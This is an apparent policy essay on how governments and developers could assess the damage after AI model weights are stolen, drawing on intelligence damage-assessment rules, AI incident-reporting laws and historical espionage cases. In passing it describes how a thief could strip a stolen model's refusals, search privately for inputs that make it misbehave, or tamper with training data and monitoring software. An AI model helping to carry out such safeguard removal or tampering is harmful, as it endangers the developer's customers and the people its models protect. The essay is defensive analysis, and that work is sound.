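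A lack of visible signs should lower the estimate more for a careless thief than for a careful one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assessor thinks there is a 70% chance that the thief is already using the model. Suppose also that use by a criminal group would have an 80% chance of producing a visible sign within three months, and use by a careful state a 10% chance. After three months without a sign, the probability that the criminal group is using the model falls from 70% to 0.7 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3), or 32%. For the state, it falls only to 68%.

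## Who assesses the damage, and by what procedure?

Nobody has published a procedure for assessing the damage from the theft of a model. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence has one for lost secrets, *Damage Assessments* (Intelligence Community Directive 732). The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments* dates it to 27 June 2014. Much of the directive would suit stolen weights, but it would not normally apply to them.

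### The American procedure for lost secrets

The directive requires intelligence agencies to assess the damage from any known or suspected unauthorized disclosure or compromise of classified national intelligence that may harm national security. An assessment is optional if the intelligence has only gone missing or been viewed without permission.

When the material comes from one agency and its loss affects no other, the head of that agency runs the assessment. The agency must first confirm this with the National Counterintelligence Executive, the official who coordinates damage assessments across the government. When the loss affects several agencies, they assess it together, and the Director of National Intelligence can put the Executive in charge. The affected agencies check the draft for factual errors. The assessors must not unduly interfere with a criminal investigation.

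The directive distinguishes a damage assessment from an equity review, which lists what may have been lost, who produced it, which departments have a stake in it and which operations it may affect. An equity review contains no analysis or recommendations. The inventory made after a weight theft is similar, and a developer that stopped there would know what was stolen but not what anyone could do with it.

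In December 2023, Congress added deadlines in title 50, section 3235a of the U.S. Code. Once the Director learns of a significant loss, they have seven days to notify the congressional intelligence committees and give a first appraisal of the damage. If the loss is actual rather than potential, the Director or the head of the agency where it originated must also start a damage assessment within those seven days, following Directive 732. The committees receive a briefing within 30 days of the start of the assessment and another every 90 days until it is finished, and they can request more. The law sets no deadline for finishing the assessment.

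Those intervals are long for assessing a model theft. The second regular briefing could come 120 days after the assessment began, and by then open-weight models would have caught up with a stolen model that had a two-month lead.

Congress had not amended the section by April 2026, when the Government Publishing Office certified a text that lists only the 2023 law as its source. Directive 732 is still on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. According to a notice there, the intelligence community's policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction", so the directive may change.

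### Applying the ten required contents to weights

The directive lists ten things that every assessment must include. Most of them carry over to a stolen model with small changes.

| Required content | Use after a weight theft |
|---|---|
| What was compromised, including sources, methods and activities | Carries over as the inventory: model version, code, agent software, keys, research notes |
| How it happened | Carries over unchanged |
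| The impact, judged by classification level, amount disclosed, duration, organisations affected and the life of the systems concerned | Classification and amount need replacing; the useful life of the model becomes central |
| Actual or potential damage to national security | Carries over as a question, but needs a new method |
| Foreign involvement and the techniques used | Carries over, with the thief's identity as an assumption to vary |
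| Weaknesses in security, staffing and other internal functions that helped the thief | Carries over unchanged |
| How likely further disclosure is, and its consequences | Carries over and matters more, because each new recipient can run the whole model |
| Where more damage may occur without corrective action | Carries over as a list of whom to warn and what to repair |
| Recommendations to prevent a repetition | Carries over unchanged |
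| A summary of findings to help with future losses | Carries over, though companies would need a way to share it |

A secret's classification level helps in assessing the damage from its loss because someone judged beforehand how much harm disclosure would do. The nearest equivalent for a model is the developer's capability rating, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels. But developers made those ratings to decide on release and safeguards, and the ratings don't reflect who the thief is or what it already had.

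The amount disclosed is a worse guide to the damage for stolen weights than for stolen documents. A spy who copies a hundred documents has usually done more harm than one who copies ten of the same kind. But a copy of the weights that lacks a few layers may not run at all, while a heavily compressed copy of the whole model may work after repair.

The directive's largest omission is the adversary's computing power. The directive has assessors look at sources, methods and onward disclosure, which makes sense for secrets because a foreign service needs analysts, not a data centre, to exploit a stolen document. Its request for an estimate of "actual or potential damage" is broad enough to cover hardware, but its list doesn't mention accelerators, engineers, the removal of safeguards or the models the thief already had. An assessor of stolen weights has to add those questions and estimate how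 long the thief would need to put the model to operational use.

### Why the directive does not cover a company's weights

The directive and the seven-day duty both concern classified national intelligence. A company's weights normally aren't classified, however dangerous the model is, so their theft wouldn't require any official to start an assessment or brief Congress. But if an intelligence agency had fine-tuned a model on classified reports, for example, the resulting weights might be classified, because the model could repeat parts of those reports.

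An agency could still choose to assess the theft of a commercial model. For losses other than classified national intelligence, the directive leaves departments to follow their own policies. But it doesn't give a volunteering agency any right to the developer's records, and it doesn't settle which agency should lead if several volunteer.

Choosing an agency to lead the assessment is awkward when the agency that wrote the lost document isn't the one that originally classified the information in it. For example, a message from a military headquarters might repeat information that a national agency had issued first. In its comments on *Draft Guidelines for the Preparation of Damage Assessments* (1983), the NSA recommended that the agency that originally classified the information lead the assessment. The NSA also wanted the organisation where the loss occurred to give the assessors all relevant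 data.

No agency classified the stolen weights, so the first recommendation doesn't identify anyone to assess the damage. By analogy, the job would go to the developer, which made the model and understands it best. But the developer's customers, investors and a possible lawsuit give it reasons to prefer a low estimate. It seems better for the government to lead the assessment, with the developer obliged to supply the data. The NSA's second recommendation would fit that arrangement well.

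### What AI laws require after a theft

Several newer laws explicitly mention the theft of weights. They require incident reports, which are a smaller task than assessing the damage, and the two American laws apply only after someone has been hurt.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, qualifies only once harm has occurred. One clause covers access or theft that "results in death or bodily injury". A theft could also qualify under a separate clause on catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. That harm must come from one of three causes, such as a cyberattack that the model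 carries out without meaningful human supervision.

The law sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover a theft that has hurt nobody either, even if an attack seems close, because the theft isn't yet a critical safety incident.

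New York's law has the same trigger but shorter deadlines. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers do not yet have to comply with them.

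Under an earlier text from the New York State Senate, the theft of weights could count as a "safety incident" before anyone was hurt, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and the final text requires an injury or death instead.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if no one has been injured. The main clause covers harm that the model's involvement "led to", which is an odd way to describe the theft of the model itself. But the glossary defines exfiltration to include access or transfer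 by any "unauthorised actor", so the drafters evidently meant to cover ordinary theft.

| Rule | When a weight theft is reportable | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | It results in death or injury, or in catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if an incident poses imminent danger | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if an incident poses imminent danger | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
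| EU code of practice | It is a serious breach, even if nobody has been hurt | 5 days, save in exceptional circumstances | Applies to companies that sign |

The two American laws also have a compute threshold. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By the formula for training, the example model would exceed that only after about 170 trillion tokens. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, which the example model would reach after about 17 trillion tokens. A very capable model could therefore fall under the EU's rules but not the American ones.

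None of the required incident reports has to include an estimate of what the thief can do. California and New York require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU's initial report contains more, including the harm so far, the chain of events, the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. A developer could use that recommendation to pass on a warning, even with incomplete information. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the duty is to report what is known and record what is missing.

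Two less obvious provisions of the EU code come closest to requiring a damage assessment. A company must update its report on the incident at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, which the glossary says includes taking measures "to assess and mitigate systemic risks related to it". The company must also revise the model's general safety report if a serious incident has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable. The safety report has to compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full ability, which is roughly the comparison an assessor needs. But the code sets no deadline for the revision beyond "a reasonable amount of time", and it doesn't require the company to estimate the thief's hardware or skills.

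A U.S. Senate bill, S. 4656, would make the theft of weights a "covered incident" in itself for contractors that supply frontier models to a federal department.

### Who holds which facts

A developer has the logs, the architecture and a working copy of the model. It can measure how often the model finds a serious flaw and how many tokens that takes, but it usually does not know how many accelerators the thief owns. Intelligence agencies are more likely to know about a foreign state's data centres, its unreleased models and the plans of its officials. They may also learn that a criminal group is offering the files for sale. Cloud companies can see who is renting a suitable set of chips.

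Testing institutes, such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, can compare the stolen model with open-weight models by running the same tests on both. They have less reason than the developer to want a particular result. But they need the developer to give them access to the stolen version, preferably with its refusals removed.

The estimate often requires multiplying a number only the developer has by one only the agency has. In the earlier example, where the model finds one serious flaw per billion tokens, a thief with 16 accelerators needs about 25 days to find one. A thief with 2,000 needs about 40 minutes, because it has 125 times as many accelerators and each produces about seven times as many tokens in the larger system. The developer can't tell which figure applies, and an agency that knows about the 2,000 accelerators can't work out how quickly the thief could find a flaw without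 the developer's success rate.

Secrecy makes this exchange difficult. Agencies don't want to reveal how they learned about a data centre, and many of the developer's engineers won't have security clearances. The developer may hesitate to give officials its architecture or unpublished test results. The developer can partly solve this by tabulating results for several amounts of hardware and letting cleared officials pick the row that matches the agency's estimate, so the agency never has to disclose that estimate. This wouldn't work as well for the thief's existing models, because the developer may need details of an unreleased model to design a fair comparison.

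The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a pilot programme for sharing intelligence with AI companies. Officials would write procedures for removing sensitive details from the intelligence or lowering its classification, and could use industry staff who hold clearances. Information that companies gave the government would be exempt from public disclosure and keep its trade-secret protection. Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or mitigate malicious foreign activity that exploits access to American AI systems. A damage assessment meant to guide warnings would arguably count as mitigation, but that provision doesn't mention damage assessments. The bill had not become law as of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated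 5 August 2026.

Another provision would have intelligence agencies track and evaluate compromises of AI systems. It covers only systems within the agencies, so it would not apply to a theft from a company's own servers.

### What has been set up since 2024?

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early analysis of this problem, describes a scenario in which an American company's new model makes AI research ten times as fast. The company plans to pause further development for at least a few months while it works on safeguards. Before it finishes, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. The state might lose control of the stronger models or use them for attacks.

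Wasil and colleagues thought the government would have few options after a theft, because nobody can "unrelease" the weights. They set out steps for the first 48 hours of a different scenario, in which a company is losing control of its own model: halting development, securing the weights and calling in experts. For theft, they offered only ways to detect and prevent it. They underestimated what a government can do afterwards. Software makers can repair flaws before the thief finds them, and a good estimate of the thief's hardware helps in deciding which repairs are urgent.

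Their general recommendations would still help with a theft. They asked for a staffed hotline, auditors inside AI companies, an AI emergency unit, written plans, regular drills and a clear division of duties among agencies. Since then, California and New York have passed laws to set up reporting channels for developers and the public, and the EU's code gives signatories a way to contact its AI Office. These partly meet the request for a hotline. But California and New York are allowed, not required, to pass reports to other authorities, so a report might not reach anyone who knows about the thief's hardware.

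There has been less progress on deciding who does what. None of the new reporting rules names an official to lead an assessment after a company loses its weights, or requires agencies to contribute information. A developer and its government could settle much of this before a theft by choosing a leader, getting security clearances for a few engineers and agreeing on the form of the hardware estimate. Making these arrangements after a theft could easily take longer than the 10 or 12 days that a well-prepared thief might need.

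## What did damage assessments after major espionage losses find?

Governments have often had to estimate the damage from stolen secrets. Trials, archives and later events sometimes show how accurate those estimates were. The best-documented cases range from atomic secrets, which took years of industrial work to use, to hacking tools that criminals and states could use within weeks.

### Atomic secrets and the supply of uranium

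The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In April 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, a staff study of what spies had contributed. It concentrates on four people. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. The physicists Bruno Pontecorvo and Allan Nunn May knew about reactors. David Greenglass, an army machinist, had helped make moulds for the explosive charges that compress the bomb's core. The staff concluded that the four had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

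The staff supported this figure by arguing that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned by the end of 1945. But the Soviet Union in 1945 was short of the uranium and undamaged factories that the United States had. An assessor would make the same mistake after a weight theft by asking how much the model had helped its developer, which may have a hundred times as many accelerators as the thief.

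The staff also explained how the secrets could have saved time. The United States had built three plants for enriching uranium, each using a different process, and gaseous diffusion had turned out to be far better than the other two. Fuchs knew that process, so the Soviet Union could avoid the two weaker ones. This explanation was plausible, but knowing about gaseous diffusion didn't help with the first Soviet bomb, which was tested in 1949 and used plutonium. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says that Soviet engineers had so much trouble with enrichment that they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

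Where the staff lacked evidence, they assumed the worst. Pontecorvo had disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950, and they assumed that the Soviet Union now had everything he knew, although nobody had proved that he was a spy. That was sensible for judging future danger, but his arrival couldn't have hastened a bomb that the Soviet Union had tested a year earlier, so the staff may have overcounted the damage he did. The study also omits Theodore Hall, who began spying at Los Alamos at 19. According to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015), the FBI had a good idea of what Hall had done by the 1950s but never had a clean case against him, and the public learned of it only near the end of his life.

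Other estimates from the time varied more. The committee's study quotes William Laurence, a science writer for the *New York Times*, who reported that Fuchs's former colleagues thought he had saved the Soviet Union at least a year. Laurence himself guessed three to ten years.

Later estimates are closer to the committee's. Holloway believed the secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. Wellerstein is more doubtful that anyone can estimate the time saved, because Soviet scientists independently repeated all the work. They didn't fully trust the stolen results, and many didn't know the results existed.

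Estimating how much time the spies saved also requires estimating when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without them, and the available forecasts disagree. American analysts predicted in October 1946 that the Soviet Union might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to a history published by the CIA. The 1949 test came earlier than that, but later than 1947, when Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, had originally promised a bomb. The American analysts had very little evidence, and Kurchatov was too optimistic.

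Holloway's account suggests that the pace of the Soviet bomb project depended more on materials and industry than on knowledge. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would get enough uranium. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the project in some way, and about half of them were mining or looking for uranium. In 1945 a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, recalled Kurchatov saying that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

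The dates support this view. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The first Soviet reactor for producing plutonium started only in June 1948, and the first bomb test followed 14 months later, just over four years after the Soviet Union received the design. The wait for uranium only partly explains the delay, because Soviet scientists also had to check Fuchs's description and fix a reactor that was out of action for a year.

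The supply of accelerators similarly limits a thief with stolen weights, but only if the thief wants to use the model on a large scale. The comparison fails for first use, because the Soviet Union had to build an entire industry before it had one bomb, while a thief can rent the few accelerators needed to run one copy.

The uranium case also shows the danger of relying too much on scarcity. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. Once the Soviet Union made prospecting a priority, it found what it needed, at first mostly in Eastern Europe. Chips are harder to produce than ore is to find, but an assessor who treats the thief's current stock of chips as a permanent limit could repeat Groves's mistake.

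Distrust slowed the Soviet Union as well. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but Stalin didn't order a research project until nearly a year later. The German invasion was the main reason, but Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that the British had planted the report. Some of the stolen material was unintentionally misleading. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and Soviet theorists eventually concluded that the design wouldn't work. Someone who steals a model can settle most such doubts in an afternoon by testing it on hard problems.

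Finally, the atomic spies had to understand what they were stealing. About 200,000 people took part in the wartime project, but the committee's staff thought that only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union data of sweeping importance. Greenglass had no scientific training, and when his courier offered to visit him again, the courier's Soviet superior said it wasn't worthwhile. By contrast, a system administrator who knows nothing about machine learning can steal the same model weights as the chief scientist, so investigators have to list suspects by access rather than expertise.

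### American warhead designs and China

In 1995 a man outside China gave the CIA a secret Chinese document, dated 1988, with information about American nuclear warheads, including the W88, the most advanced small warhead in the American arsenal. According to *Cox Report and the Threat from China* (Cirincione, 1999), much of the information was already public, but the document also gave the secret radius of the W88's primary stage, the fission bomb that sets off the rest of the warhead. In 1999 a House committee disclosed that the CIA's source had been acting under the direction of Chinese intelligence. Nobody outside China knew why China would reveal what it had stolen.

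In February 1999 the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, ordered a damage assessment. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), Robert Walpole, a senior intelligence officer for nuclear programmes, assembled a team from the intelligence agencies, the FBI, the Defense and Energy Departments and the weapons laboratories, which sent warhead designers. A panel of outsiders under Admiral David Jeremiah then read the draft, questioned the team and agreed with its findings. The process took about two months.

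Walpole told his team to separate what they knew, what they didn't know, what they couldn't know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience. The published findings fit these five categories well, although they aren't labeled that way. The table matches each category with a finding and with a statement an assessor might make after a weight theft.

| Category | Finding about China | Possible statement about stolen weights |
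|---|---|---|
| Known | China obtained classified warhead information by espionage | The intruder's account read all 2 terabytes |
| Not known | Whether China passed it to other countries | How many accelerators the thief has |
| Not knowable | How much each source contributed to China's progress | How much of a rival's next model came from the weights, if the rival also used distillation and its own research |
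| Judged from evidence | Espionage probably accelerated China's programme | The thief can remove the refusals with little loss of ability |
| Speculated from experience | China might be readier to share its older technology, now that it has newer | A state would save the model for an important target |

The distinction between "not known" and "not knowable" helps in deciding what to ask intelligence officers to investigate. It makes sense to ask how many accelerators a thief has, because they can try to find out. Asking exactly how much the weights contributed to a rival's progress would waste their time, because the rival itself may not know.

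The team found that espionage had let China concentrate on promising designs and avoid poor ones. China had also learned from published papers, scientific contacts, press leaks, declassified documents and its own research, and the team said nobody could determine how much each source had contributed. At the time, the team saw no apparent modernisation of China's deployed strategic forces.

A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox had already reached a much harsher view, which became public in May 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the committee claimed that China had stolen information on seven warheads and that Chinese design information was now "on a par with our own". It also claimed that the stolen secrets had helped China build and test its next generation of weapons, which China might begin producing in series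 within a decade. But the committee conceded that so much was unknown that it was hard to say how far the losses had accelerated China's programme.

The committee's nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved the report unanimously, but two of the Democrats later distanced themselves from its tone. John Spratt called the phrase about parity "a reach". Norm Dicks admitted that the report was a worst-case assessment, according to Cirincione, a former congressional staff member then at the Carnegie Endowment. The committee spent most of its six months on satellite exports and heard testimony about nuclear espionage on only two days. Cirincione counted three witnesses on that subject and called the report propaganda.

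*China*, a longer Congressional Research Service report on the affair, covers the dispute. The Stanford physicist W. K. H. Panofsky found the committee's allegations largely unsupported and thought it had either overstated the effect of the losses or not stated it at all. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that almost all of its important findings rested on classified evidence. That may well be true, but it meant outsiders could not check the findings.

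The intelligence agencies' April assessment also had critics. Some suspected that officials would play down the losses to protect President Clinton's policy of engagement with China, and argued that only an outside review could make the findings credible. The outside panel agreed with the findings but warned that the agencies had "too little depth" of expertise. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had visited his Chinese counterparts, argued that China had made its important advances without spying. The president's intelligence advisory board rejected both the extreme view that China had learned very little and the opposite view that it had nearly duplicated the W88. It considered the April assessment the most accurate.

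Later events changed the assessment of what China had stolen more than the assessment of the theft's effect. By October 2000, intelligence agencies had reportedly concluded that China had obtained more secrets about missiles, including their heat shields, than about nuclear weapons. The FBI had earlier concentrated on one laboratory, Los Alamos, and one scientist there, Wen Ho Lee, but it moved much of its investigation from the laboratories to the Pentagon and its contractors. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. They indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling information, he pleaded guilty to one, and the judge apologised to him. If investigators first suspect the wrong person, an assessor who accepts their conclusion could also misjudge what the thief took.

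China did modernise its missiles, though slowly. The Cox Committee thought a new mobile missile, the DF-31, could be in service by 2002, but the Pentagon later dated its deployment to about 2006. In 2015 the Pentagon also reported that China had put multiple warheads on some of its older DF-5 missiles. Neither development shows how much espionage helped China.

In 1999 it was reassuring that no stolen feature had appeared on a deployed weapon. Cirincione supported his criticism of the Cox report by quoting James Mulvenon, a RAND analyst, who said that stealing technology was only half the battle. Engineers with a stolen warhead design still have to develop, test and manufacture a weapon. Much less work remains after model weights are stolen, so a lack of visible results is reassuring for weeks or months at most. The two cases are more alike if the thief is a rival AI developer with its own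 engineers. It would use the stolen model as one source among several, and an assessor would find it as hard as Walpole's team did to determine what the theft contributed.

### Agents and documents

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. He exposed nearly all the CIA's important agents in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government executed at least ten of them. A team from across the intelligence agencies assessed the damage, and Director of Central Intelligence John Deutch reported its main conclusions to Congress in late 1995.

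The team found that the harm extended well beyond the lost agents. After catching some of them, Moscow used agents it controlled to send the CIA selected information, some of it true. Some CIA officers knew or suspected that Moscow controlled these sources, but the agency passed the reports to senior officials, including presidents, without adequate warning. Some of the reports concerned Soviet and Russian weapons and might have influenced what the Pentagon bought. The assessors therefore had to review years of intelligence reports and ask who had relied on them.

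Theft alone doesn't cause this kind of harm, since the developer's own copy of the weights works as before. But an intruder who could read the weights may also have been able to change something, such as the data for the next model or the software that monitors use by staff. A developer that looks only for what left its network could miss such changes. It can compare its files with backups, but it first has to establish that the backups predate the intrusion. If the intruder altered training data months ago, the developer may have to re-examine every model it has trained since, much as the CIA had to reread its reports.

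Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied classified documents and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. Officials disagreed about which documents to count as lost. In September 2016 the House intelligence committee said he had removed 1.5 million documents. The Defense Department had reviewed all of them as a precaution, while the intelligence agencies had assessed only a small part. The committee objected to the agencies' approach because it left the damage from most of the documents unexamined.

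An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment called the scope of the loss from Edward Snowden's leak "staggering", but the government blacked out almost every detail in the version it released. In June 2014, James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, told the *Washington Post* that Snowden had apparently taken less than officials first thought, because he had not managed to download much of what he had looked at. Clapper still considered the damage profound.

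Critics disputed both the number of documents and the harm. Snowden said he had handed his documents to journalists and taken none to Russia, and the journalists Glenn Greenwald and Barton Gellman accused officials of presenting documents he could have accessed as documents he had given away. The government replied that it had to plan as if foreign intelligence services had the whole collection. Neither side could settle the question, because the officials who knew of any specific losses couldn't describe them in public.

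This dispute would matter less for the weights, because a thief either has a working copy or doesn't. It would arise again over everything else the intruder could have read, such as research notes, messages and code.

### When is it right to count the worst case?

The Joint Committee's staff, the Cox Committee and the Defense Department all leaned towards the worst case. For some decisions, they were right to do so. It makes sense to act on a possible loss if its probability is greater than a certain threshold:

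> threshold = cost of acting ÷ harm prevented if the loss is real

Suppose replacing a password costs $1,000 and a thief could do $1 million of damage with it. The developer should then replace it if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the intruder took it, which in practice means replacing every password within the intruder's reach. Now suppose an emergency programme of software repairs would cost $20 million and prevent $100 million of harm if the thief can use the model for attacks. That programme is worthwhile only if the probability that the thief can do so is above 20%, so the people paying for it need the assessor's best estimate. If the assessor gives them the worst case without saying so, they may pay for a programme they would otherwise have rejected.

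Worst-case assumptions also become less believable when an assessor combines them. An assessor might assume a complete copy, plentiful hardware, excellent engineers, no performance loss from removing the model's refusals, and an immediate attack. If each assumption has a one-in-five chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 3,125. The real figure would be higher, because a thief with good hardware is also likely to have good engineers, but it would still be far below one in five. Readers who see only the result can't tell how unlikely the combination is.

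The opposite error is to count only what investigators can prove. The intelligence agencies' narrower review of Snowden's documents made this error, which would be worse for a developer with poor logs because missing records would make its loss look smaller. An assessor can avoid both errors by reporting both the worst case and the best estimate, with the probability of each and the decisions each is suited to.

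### Stolen hacking tools

Hacking tools resemble model weights more than bomb designs do because, like weights, they work when copied. In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. A CIA task force investigated and reported that October. Part of its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) is public because prosecutors later used it as evidence in court, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden.

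The CIA's task force concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. It couldn't narrow the range because the hacking tools had been on a development network that didn't monitor its users. Users shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on copying files to removable drives. The CIA discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force wrote that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state that kept quiet about it, the agency might still have been unaware of the loss.

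An assessor can still draw inferences without logs. For example, the task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have the network's Gold folder, which held the final versions of the tools. Gold was better protected than the other folders, and its size, several terabytes, made it harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older material even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use.

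These reasons would be weaker for stolen weights. A lack of publication is some evidence that WikiLeaks, which exists to publish, doesn't have the files, but it is almost no evidence that a state doesn't have them. The example model is about as large as Gold, but a thief can compress weights and then repair the damage, which doesn't work for programs. Better protection is a good reason for confidence if investigators check that it was working at the time.

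In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of stealing the tools, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison. The conviction did not establish how much he had taken.

The leak also harmed the CIA in a way that didn't depend on anyone using the tools. Salon's *The CIA's cyber intelligence unit had terrible cybersecurity, inquiry finds* (2020) reports that it enabled researchers at the security firm Symantec to link the agency to a hacking group they had been following since 2011. Stolen weights could expose the developer's customers in a somewhat similar way. Someone with a copy can privately search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then use them against companies that rely on the same model. After a theft, the developer may therefore have to warn both the model's users and the makers of software that the model could attack.

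The task force also criticised the CIA's hackers for building weapons without preparing "mitigation packages" in case somebody exposed the weapons. An AI developer could prepare such a package for each model before any theft, including a list of the flaws the model can find and the companies to contact.

The theft of the NSA's tools did more visible harm. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering them in August 2016, and on 14 April 2017 it published a set that included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers without human help, and within days it had infected more than 200,000 of them in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health trusts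 in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

The government has published no damage assessment of this theft, and nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. In 2019 Symantec reported that a hacking group, which other researchers had linked to China, was using versions of some of the tools in March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. The group may have captured the tools when the NSA used them in an attack. If so, an assessment that considered only the Shadow Brokers would have missed another user.

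WannaCry is strong evidence that a stolen capability can spread fast. Its makers launched a worldwide attack 28 days after EternalBlue was published, and they didn't have to find the flaw themselves. The Soviet Union needed four years to turn Fuchs's description into a bomb. Running a large model takes more hardware and preparation than running EternalBlue, but a time to operational use of 10 to 129 days is far closer to WannaCry's 28 days than to the four years for the bomb.

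The NSA reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw once it learned of the theft, and Microsoft released a repair on 14 March 2017, 59 days before WannaCry. Computers with the repair were safe from this method of attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it, and some were using versions of Windows for which no free repair was available until the attack had begun. The earlier example allowed 45 days for software makers to repair the worst flaws, but no time for users to install the repairs. If installation takes another 60 days, the warning has to come 105 days before the thief is ready.

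Stolen weights are more dangerous than EternalBlue in one respect. EternalBlue exploited a single flaw, so it became less useful as people patched their computers. A model that can find flaws can still be useful after software makers have fixed everything it found in the developer's tests, because the thief can use it to search their next version.

### Does tacit knowledge protect a stolen model?

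Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made the best-known argument that stolen technology is less useful than it looks. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), they asked why China, with so many engineers and spies, still had trouble matching American weapons.

They argue that a modern fighter aircraft has so many interacting parts that small errors in design or manufacture can ruin its performance. Engineers learn to find and correct these errors through long experience. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can't fully write down, and it is spread over large organisations. Stolen drawings don't include this knowledge, so the thief's own engineers have to acquire it by trial and error, with their own test equipment and suppliers. This may take nearly as long as designing the aircraft from scratch.

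Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new type of battleship, the *Dreadnought*, within a few years, because its existing industry could supply most of what it needed. China had much more difficulty matching the American F-22 with its J-20 fighter, despite extensive espionage, and for years couldn't make a satisfactory engine for the J-20. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and the J-20 in 2017.

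Groves had made a similar argument about the atomic bomb. As Wellerstein describes it, he thought that a country starting from nothing would have to reinvent countless tricks of the trade. Secrecy was therefore worthwhile if it increased the time and resources that other countries needed to build the bomb, even if it couldn't stop them for ever.

The argument explains the atomic and warhead cases well, but it is about making a copy. Somebody who steals a fighter's drawings still has to build the fighter, while somebody who steals weights already has the finished product, including whatever the developer's staff learned by trial and error about how to train it. Stealing weights is more like stealing the aircraft itself and being able to copy it for free.

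Tacit knowledge still protects the developer when the thief needs skills that the weights don't provide. Moving a model to Huawei's chips is one example, but that probably takes weeks or months, far less than the twelve years that separated the two fighters.

The need for tacit knowledge gives more protection against attacks that require physical skill. A model can explain how to grow a virus, but a person still has to do the work by hand, and errors that are hard to put into words can spoil it. GPT-6 Astra's results at troubleshooting virology experiments suggest that a model may supply part of this missing knowledge. Hacking has no such physical step, so an assessor should give tacit knowledge much less weight when estimating the danger to computer networks.

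Gilli and Gilli's argument applies most strongly to a rival developer that wants to build the next model. A company that stole only the weights would have to develop its own training methods, as China had to develop its engines. Distillation would mainly help it match the stolen model, and going further would take original research.

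## How do the estimates combine for one theft and three kinds of thief?

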